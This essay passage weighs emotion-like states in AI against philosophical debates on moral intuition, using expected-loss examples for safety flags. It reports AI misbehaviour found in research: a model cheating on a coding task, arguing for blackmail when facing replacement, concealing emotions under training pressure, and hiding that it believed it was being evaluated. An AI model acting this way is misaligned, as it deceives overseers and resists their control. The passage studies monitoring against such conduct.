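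A designer who only wants a flag needs much less than this. The machine has to interpret situations to raise the flag, and a learned concept of danger that responds to the size of a drug dose may be good enough for that. The concept does not have to narrow the machine's attention or speed up its decisions. In the blackmail test, an agent that could think only about its coming replacement would probably have been more dangerous.

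### Watching the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues propose monitoring the vectors while a model is in use. If the "desperate" or "angry" vector became unusually active, the company could examine the output more closely, pass the case to a person, or try to calm the model's internal state. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, describes this approach as a useful kind of psychiatric monitoring.

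The best argument for such a monitor is that the problem may not show in a model's writing. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" in the adding task, the model cheated more often but gave no clear sign of desperation in its text. Its reasoning read like that of a competent programmer who had noticed a shortcut.

False alarms are likely, though. The "desperate" vector also rose during a real coding session when the model detected that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to finish, and it can rise when a user writes about an eviction notice. Sofroniew and colleagues give no error rates for a monitor, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company runs 100,000 coding sessions and the model cheats in 100 of them. A monitor that detects 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 2% of the honest sessions will flag 90 sessions with cheating and 1,998 without, so only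 about 4% of its alarms will be correct. Stopping every flagged session would be very disruptive, but having a second program check all 2,088 might be reasonable.

A monitor for extreme emotions could also miss deliberate wrongdoing. When "nervous" was suppressed, the model sounded confident as it argued that blackmail was justified. An agent that harms people without showing agitation might never trigger an alarm for desperation or anger. A designer could add an alarm for unusually low nervousness, but it would presumably go off in many ordinary conversations.

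Using the readings in training is riskier than using them to trigger a review. If developers penalize a model for expressing negative emotions, it may learn to hide them while the underlying vectors still influence its behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that this concealment could spread to other matters. They would rather train the model from the start on texts in which people and AI systems handle setbacks well.

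Anthropic soon used emotion vectors in its own safety work. In April 2026, it used them, among other tools, to examine the internal activity of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, during misaligned behavior. By the end of the year, the company had more reason to look inside its models, because people can learn less from reading a model's output when it writes down less of its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

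According to Lindsey's December 3 account, the monitors Anthropic now runs on models in use build on tools that translate internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two copies of the model, one that describes the activity in words and one that tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

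Unlike an emotion vector, a description in words could include what the emotion is about. "Afraid that the user has taken too much" and "afraid of being replaced" call for different responses, even if the "afraid" vector is equally high. But the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

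Other researchers try to detect misconduct directly rather than through emotion. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies attempts to earn a reward by cheating, and detectors that pick it up in real time. Such a detector is probably the better choice for a company that mainly wants to stop cheating, since it doesn't depend on the model being desperate when it cheats. An emotion monitor might still be useful for wrongs that nobody has thought to build a detector for, if the model reacts to them at all.

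## Should a reaction overrule a calculation, and must it be felt?

An alarm is useful only if somebody has decided what should happen when it goes off. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about what people should do when a strong gut reaction conflicts with a seemingly good argument.

### Repugnance at cloning

In 1997, soon after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, the American bioethicist Leon Kass published "The Wisdom of Repugnance", an essay against cloning people. He argued that human cloning repels people because they immediately feel that it violates things they rightly hold dear. In crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". Few people can fully justify their revulsion at incest or cannibalism, and Kass thought this made the revulsion no less valid.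 He concluded that anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread repugnance has to make the case against it.

Kass also gave reasons. A cloned child would have a single parent, which he thought would confuse what it means to be a father, a sister or a grandparent. The first attempts to clone a person would probably also have led to many failed pregnancies, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. So someone who was revolted by human cloning in 1997 was right to want it stopped, at least for the time being, even if she couldn't have said why. Repugnance is most useful in cases like this, when it holds people back while they work out the arguments.

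But McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, point out that Kass's repugnance extends well beyond cloning. It covers in vitro fertilization, which is now routine, and licking ice cream in public, which he considers unacceptable because it disgusts him. He also accepts that reason can overrule repugnance, as when a surgeon cuts into a body to save it from something worse. He therefore needs a way to tell when repugnance is wise, and McConnell and Kennett find none in his essay.

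### Disgust at interracial marriage

Many people once felt a similar repugnance at marriage between people of different races. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. By 2021 the figure was 94%. Disapproval need not involve disgust, but the disgust some people did feel had much of what Kass looks for. It was widespread and immediate, and those who felt it often thought they were defending the natural order.

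A flag can predict people's reactions perfectly and still deserve no authority. If a machine had issued marriage licenses in 1958 with a flag fitted to the public's reactions, it would have flagged interracial couples. The flag would have accurately predicted what people would reject, but giving it a veto would have denied licenses to couples who were harming nobody.

In software, Kass's position amounts to a veto that people can lift by giving a good enough reason. A mistaken veto on cloning would delay it. The couple in 1958 would have had to wait until they persuaded the people they disgusted. The rule is much more attractive when the burden of argument falls on a laboratory or a government than on the targets of the disgust.

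McConnell and Kennett also argue that if one person is repelled by same-sex marriage and another by attempts to ban it, repugnance cannot settle which of them is right. They conclude that repugnance can inform a moral judgment but cannot justify one by itself.

### Good data and good training

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, argues that a learned reaction is reliable only if the learner has met a representative range of cases and received feedback that reflects what matters. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean is poorly prepared for ice fishing in Manitoba, and an instructor who prizes the wrong fish will train students to catch them well.

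On this account, disgust at interracial marriage came from bad feedback, because neighbors and relatives rewarded the disgust. Greene thinks people's reactions serve them fairly well in everyday dealings within their own group but much less well in disputes between groups. He accepts that empathy with gay relatives and friends helped change many Americans' views of same-sex marriage, so the same kind of learning can undo a prejudice.

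Greene thinks the reaction to the footbridge dilemma comes from unrepresentative cases. Violent pushing ends badly in nearly everyone's experience, but in the dilemma it is assumed to produce the best result. He compares people who refuse to push with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after experimenters have let it eat until it is full, leaving a pile of pellets on the floor. He imagines one such rat saying that pressing is a duty and another saying that any rat of good character would press. A third feels the same urge but stops because it notices that pressing does nobody any good.

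In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Peter Singer (2005) argues from evolution to a similar conclusion. For most of human history, people could attack each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans evolved strong reactions to those acts and none to flipping switches. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. He concludes that the switch and footbridge cases very probably do not differ in any morally relevant way, and that a bystander should push.

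One could reply that "five deaths are worse than one" is also an intuition. Greene answers that this intuition attaches value to a goal rather than a type of action, so it doesn't depend on how pushing has turned out in the past. His answer explains why the belief might hold up in strange cases, but not why it should be the only belief that counts. Dismissing the reaction against pushing also requires judging that muscular force makes no moral difference, which brain scans cannot show. Singer accepts that the data alone cannot prove any moral view right or wrong.

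### A forecast that might be wrong

Philosophers can stipulate that the large man's body will stop the trolley, but a robot on a real bridge has to estimate it. Let q be the probability that his body stops the trolley, and r the probability that the five will die if it keeps coming. They might, after all, jump clear. The expected deaths are

push: 1 + 5 × r × (1 − q)

do nothing: 5 × r

Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people saves lives on average only if the probability that the five would otherwise die, multiplied by the probability that his body would stop the trolley, is greater than 0.2. A robot that puts both probabilities at 0.9 gets 0.81 and pushes. But if the five really have an even chance of jumping clear, and a man's body stops a trolley three times in ten, the product is 0.15 and more people die on average if the robot pushes.

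The reaction against pushing comes from a world where violence seldom brings the benefits people expect from it, so the reaction may contain information about the forecast that the calculation lacks. This is consistent with Greene's argument, which concerns cases where the violent act truly has the best outcome, but a robot is never guaranteed to be in such a case.

His account suggests giving a flag more power in situations like those it learned from and less in unfamiliar ones. But forecasts are also likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations, so a designer who reduces the flag's power there should not automatically give that power to the calculation.

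### What a push reveals about the pusher

The philosopher Peter Railton has a higher opinion of gut reactions. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he argues that affect is a flexible learning system that keeps updating people's sense of what is worth doing. If he is right, the footbridge reaction may track a good reason that people cannot put into words.

In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) looked for that reason by polling his ethics students on new cases. In "Beckon", a large man stands across the track and cannot see the trolley. If the bystander beckons, the man will step forward, and the trolley will hit him and stop. In "Wave", waving makes the five workers step off the track, but a sixth worker also sees the wave and steps onto the track. In "Bus", a suicide bomber runs at the closing doors of a crowded bus, and a passenger who is getting off can push a large man into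 him. If the passenger does, the bomb kills the bomber and the large man on the sidewalk instead of the bomber and five people inside the bus.

Railton also asked the students how their trust in a roommate or friend would change if they learned that person had done each of these things.

| Case | Should do it | Would trust them more | Would trust them less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 18% |
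| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% |

Beckoning takes no force, yet students rejected it about as often as the push from the footbridge, and most approved of the violent push in the bus case. An aversion to violent movements explains neither result. Railton suggests that people imagine the whole scene, including what sort of person could act that way. It takes unusual callousness to shove a man off a bridge, or to lure him to his death with a friendly gesture. Although 41% of the students had said that the man on the footbridge should be pushed, none would trust the pusher more, so disagreement alone doesn't explain their distrust. Other researchers have found that people who favor pushing tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy.

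Railton acknowledges that these were informal polls, with 33 to 45 answers per question, and that the students saw the results of earlier questions. The pattern is still hard to explain with a simpler rule. For example, a test for using someone as a means would flag Beckon, but also turning the trolley onto the loop, which 90% of the students approved.

Singer thinks the push is right, but he concedes that we might withhold praise from people capable of it, for fear that they will push strangers off high places when it saves nobody. This concession matters more to a designer than the verdict on the push, because a designer chooses how a robot is disposed to act in every situation it meets, and every copy will share that disposition. If the reaction tracks whether an agent is safe to have around, it may be a better guide to what to build than to what a bystander should do on the bridge.

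However, the inference from pushing to callousness depends on facts about people. A robot might push because it calculated that pushing was the better choice. Its decision would then not be evidence that it lacks empathy, though people might still distrust it.

### The experienced nurse

In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, Allman and Woodward (2008) compare moral intuition with professional skill. In one of their examples, a novice nurse is looking after a premature baby who seems a little lethargic and whose temperature has dropped but is still normal. An experienced colleague thinks the baby looks "funny". She notices mottled skin and a rounded belly, questions the novice and tells the doctor that the baby is in big trouble. The baby has an early infection that would probably have killed her.

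The experienced nurse might not have been able to state a rule, but she had seen many babies and had learned from later medical tests whether she was right. Moral reactions seldom get feedback like that. No test can confirm, for example, that cloning is wrong. In a related reply to Railton and to Allman and Woodward, *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that sophisticated learning doesn't by itself entitle philosophers to rely on their moral intuitions, and that they still owe reasons for thinking those intuitions trustworthy. Designers of flags have the same problem, because a flag that predicts human judgments well may be reproducing the mistakes in those judgments.

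The nurse also called someone who could investigate her hunch instead of starting treatment based on it. A machine can do that too.

### Weighing a reaction as evidence

If a reaction is evidence, its strength depends on how much more often it occurs when an act is wrong than when it is acceptable:

odds of wrong after the flag = odds before × (flag rate for wrong acts ÷ flag rate for acceptable acts)

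Suppose that one in ten of the actions a care robot's calculation approves is seriously wrong, so the odds that an approved action is wrong are 1 to 9. In familiar situations, the flag goes up for 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the acceptable ones. A wrong action is therefore 16 times as likely to be flagged as an acceptable one, so the odds that a flagged action is wrong are 16 to 9, a 64% chance. In unfamiliar situations, the flag goes up for 60% of the wrong actions and 40% of the acceptable ones. A wrong action is then only 1.5 times as likely to be flagged, and the chance that a flagged action is wrong is 14%.

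The robot can then go ahead, block the action or ask a person. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to carrying out a wrong action, 20 to blocking an acceptable one, and 5 to asking a person, which takes time and attention. All these numbers are invented. The table gives the expected loss for each choice.

| Chance that the action is wrong | Go ahead | Block | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 19.4 | 5 |
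| 14% | 14 | 17.2 | 5 |
| 64% | 64 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 90 | 2 | 5 |

Asking is the best option when the chance that the action is wrong is between 5% and 75%. Above 75%, a veto is better. A veto can also be better when there is no time to ask. If a trolley is ten seconds away, for example, the robot must either go ahead or block the action. It would block if the chance were 64% and go ahead if it were 14%.

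The table is based on the assumption that the person decides correctly, but a clerk who reviewed a flagged interracial marriage in 1958 might well have shared the public's disgust. Review works better if the machine can show the reviewer what triggered the flag, so that she can judge whether "the couple are of different races" is a reason to object.

Singer objects to treating intuitions as evidence at all. He criticizes reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other. Singer argues that scientists cannot discard observations, but a moral theory could conflict with every common intuition and still be the best theory. He attributes many people's reactions to abortion or euthanasia, for instance, to growing up in a society that Christianity dominated for nearly 2,000 years. He accepts a wide version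 of the method, in which such a history can count against an intuition, but considers it close to empty. It is still useful to a designer, because if a reaction comes from a source that produces many false alarms, the ratio in the formula falls and the reaction should count for less.

### A check on grand theories

Some people value gut reactions mainly as protection against clever reasoning. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he deliberates, he finds only reasons to turn Jim in, but compassion stops him. McConnell and Kennett discuss this as a case in which an emotion corrects beliefs that are consistent but false. Opponents of utilitarianism use reactions in the same way. In Dostoevsky's *The Karamazov Brothers*, Ivan asks his brother whether he would build a happy and peaceful world if it required torturing one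 small child, and his brother says no.

Greene replies that such examples rely on worlds where horrible acts have wonderful results. Critics say, for example, that utilitarianism could approve of slavery if it made people happier overall. Greene asks who would agree to be a slave for half their life to own one for the other half. He also points out that utilitarian theory has corrected gut reactions. The early utilitarians used it against some of the firmest moral convictions of their day when they opposed slavery, supported women's rights and, in Jeremy Bentham's case, defended gay people.

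History therefore supports both sides, but it matters what the reaction is allowed to do. Huck's compassion stopped him from harming somebody, whereas disgust at interracial marriage led people to interfere with others who were doing no harm. A designer could let a flag block only actions that injure or coerce someone. This rule would protect Jim and still allow the couple to get their marriage license. But people tend to see harm in whatever disgusts them, so the designer would have to define injury independently of the flag.

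Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats intuitions partly as evidence and partly as a safety check. Claude should adjust its principles and intuitions in light of each other instead of adopting one fixed framework. It may reach controversial conclusions when discussing ethics, but it should have a strong default toward conventional behavior when it acts. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to murder, lying and torture, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. A short list of absolute prohibitions works as a veto. For other objections, the constitution favors raising concerns or declining to take part over more drastic action.

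This division is sensible because a mistaken thought does much less damage than a mistaken act. The check relies on widely shared values rather than revulsion, so it is less likely to repeat the error of 1958, when most Americans thought interracial marriage was wrong. The risk remains, because that view was also widely shared. The constitution is also a statement of what Anthropic wants, and only tests can establish how Claude behaves.

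### Moral zombies

In all these arguments, the machine's reaction could be just a number. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that a being without feelings cannot be a moral agent. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and Véliz regards algorithms as a kind of moral zombie. She argues that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt somebody. In her view, a machine that feels nothing has at most a list of values, perhaps with numbers for their importance. It doesn't care about any of them, so it cannot act for moral reasons or answer for what it does.

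The comparison with psychopaths gives this view some support. Singer describes research on two patients whose ventromedial brain region was damaged early in life. They lied, stole and acted violently without remorse, and they had much stronger psychopathic tendencies than people injured later. This suggests that people need emotion to learn morality as well as to apply it. But two patients are a small sample, and they had lost both the function and the feeling of emotion, so we cannot tell from their behavior whether a machine with only the function would turn out the same way.

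Véliz is most persuasive about responsibility. If nothing in a care robot understands the harm it does, blaming the robot is pointless, and the people who built and deployed it have to answer for the harm. But a flag doesn't need to be responsible for anything, and it can work without feeling, as a smoke alarm does.

### Appearing to feel

Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, began a 2010 paper with the same worry, that robots that followed rules without emotions would be "psychopathic" and dangerous. But he argued that robots might one day learn to appear emotional and fully moral, and that relying on appearance could be less of a problem than it sounds, because people don't inspect each other's inner states either. A patient accepts that a nurse cares about him because of how she looks at, talks to and handles him. If appearances are enough between people, it is hard to see why we should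 require more of a robot.

This argument applies the same standard to people and machines, and it doesn't depend on a test of consciousness, which nobody has. Its weakness is that appearance and conduct usually go together in people, whereas a robot's designer can separate them. A nurse who winces at a patient's pain will probably handle him more gently, but a robot's wince may have no connection to its grip. Appearance alone may also achieve little, since people found Bigman and Gray's expressive medical computer hardly more acceptable than the unexpressive one.

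### What a flag has to do

On a functional view, a machine needs more than the appearance of emotion but doesn't have to feel anything. It must have an internal state that responds to the right features of a situation and changes what the machine does. Researchers can test for this by altering the state and watching the behavior, as they have done with emotion vectors. If feeling affects how well a machine avoids wrongs, the effect should show up in tests of its conduct. Otherwise, a flag will work just as well without feeling.

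Scheutz argues in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* that affect is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions. A machine might make them by reasoning alone, and a machine with affect might have the wrong reactions or something like an affective disorder. He thinks affect could still help when a machine faces a case its designers didn't foresee.

### Emotion without character

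A reaction can have the right effect today and disappear tomorrow. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that language models have emotion-like states that influence their behavior, but argues that they lack character, meaning a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions. Character on this account requires three further things:

- **Stakes of its own.** Some internal variables must matter to whether the system can keep operating, as a robot's battery does. A model can ignore a sentence about a flat battery, but a robot cannot ignore the flat battery.
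- **Continuity over time.** Past events must change how the system evaluates new ones. Looking up a record of them is not enough.
- **A model of itself.** The system must tie its history and values together as its own, so that a new prompt cannot simply replace them.

Zare takes the ideal from Aristotle, who distinguished a person who does the right thing against her inclinations from a virtuous person, whose feelings and reasons agree. The two may act identically, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching their actions for a while. Zare proposes disturbing a system's internal state, then stopping and measuring whether it recovers. The test should also include a second system that behaves the same way under evaluation but learned to do so differently, for instance by responding to cues that it is being evaluated. Recovery wouldn't prove virtue, because a vicious disposition can be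 just as stable.

The most important part of this for a flag is stability. Zare cites evidence that the values language models express become less consistent as conversations get longer, and a flag that weakens after two hours on a ward is a poor safeguard. Zare also notes the role of perception, since two agents with identical dispositions can act differently if one misreads the situation. A care robot might have a strong aversion to restraining patients but fail to notice that a tightly tucked sheet is a restraint.

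The requirement that a machine have stakes of its own is harder to recommend. In the blackmail test, Claude's trouble began with a threat to its continued operation. Zare acknowledges that a self-preserving system can be dangerous and that having stakes does not by itself give a system good values. A designer who wants a dependable alarm could aim for stable values and continuity without self-preservation. The machine would not be virtuous in Zare's sense, but patients might well be safer with it.

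### Scheutz's dilemma

Scheutz thinks designers face a moral problem whatever they do about affect. Suppose a robot is helping an old woman out of bed and she shows that she is in pain. If the robot doesn't react, she may conclude that it doesn't care, and that will hurt her. If it displays sympathy it doesn't have, she may become attached to a machine that isn't attached to her, which leaves her open to exploitation. If its sympathy is genuine, it can have negative states of its own, and the designer may have built something that suffers.

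Scheutz regards genuine affect as the lesser evil. He doubts that anyone will stop the development of such robots, and he thinks people will bond with them regardless, since people already attribute human qualities to robot vacuum cleaners. A robot that could itself suffer from unrequited love would at least make the relationship less one-sided. He openly proposes accepting some possible suffering in machines to reduce suffering in people.

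Whether robots should have affect depends largely on whether they need it to respond well. Scheutz argues that surface rules linking a facial expression to a response will fail in cases nobody planned for, but he grants that a program can recognize a user's emotion and adapt to it without having any emotion itself. The robot could stop lifting when the woman winces, ask where it hurts and call a nurse. If she asked whether it felt sorry for her, it could tell her that it is a machine that watches for signs of pain. Some patients would find this cold, which is a real drawback but probably a smaller one than creating large numbers of robots that can suffer.

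A felt flag would also increase suffering, because false alarms would hurt as much as correct ones. With the invented rates for familiar situations, 1,000 approved actions include 100 wrong ones and 900 acceptable ones. The flag catches 80 of the wrong actions but also flags 45 of the acceptable ones. If each flag were a pang of guilt or dread, every robot would suffer 45 needless pangs per 1,000 approved actions, or 360 in unfamiliar situations. If an unfelt signal can catch the same errors, the designer has a moral reason to use it.
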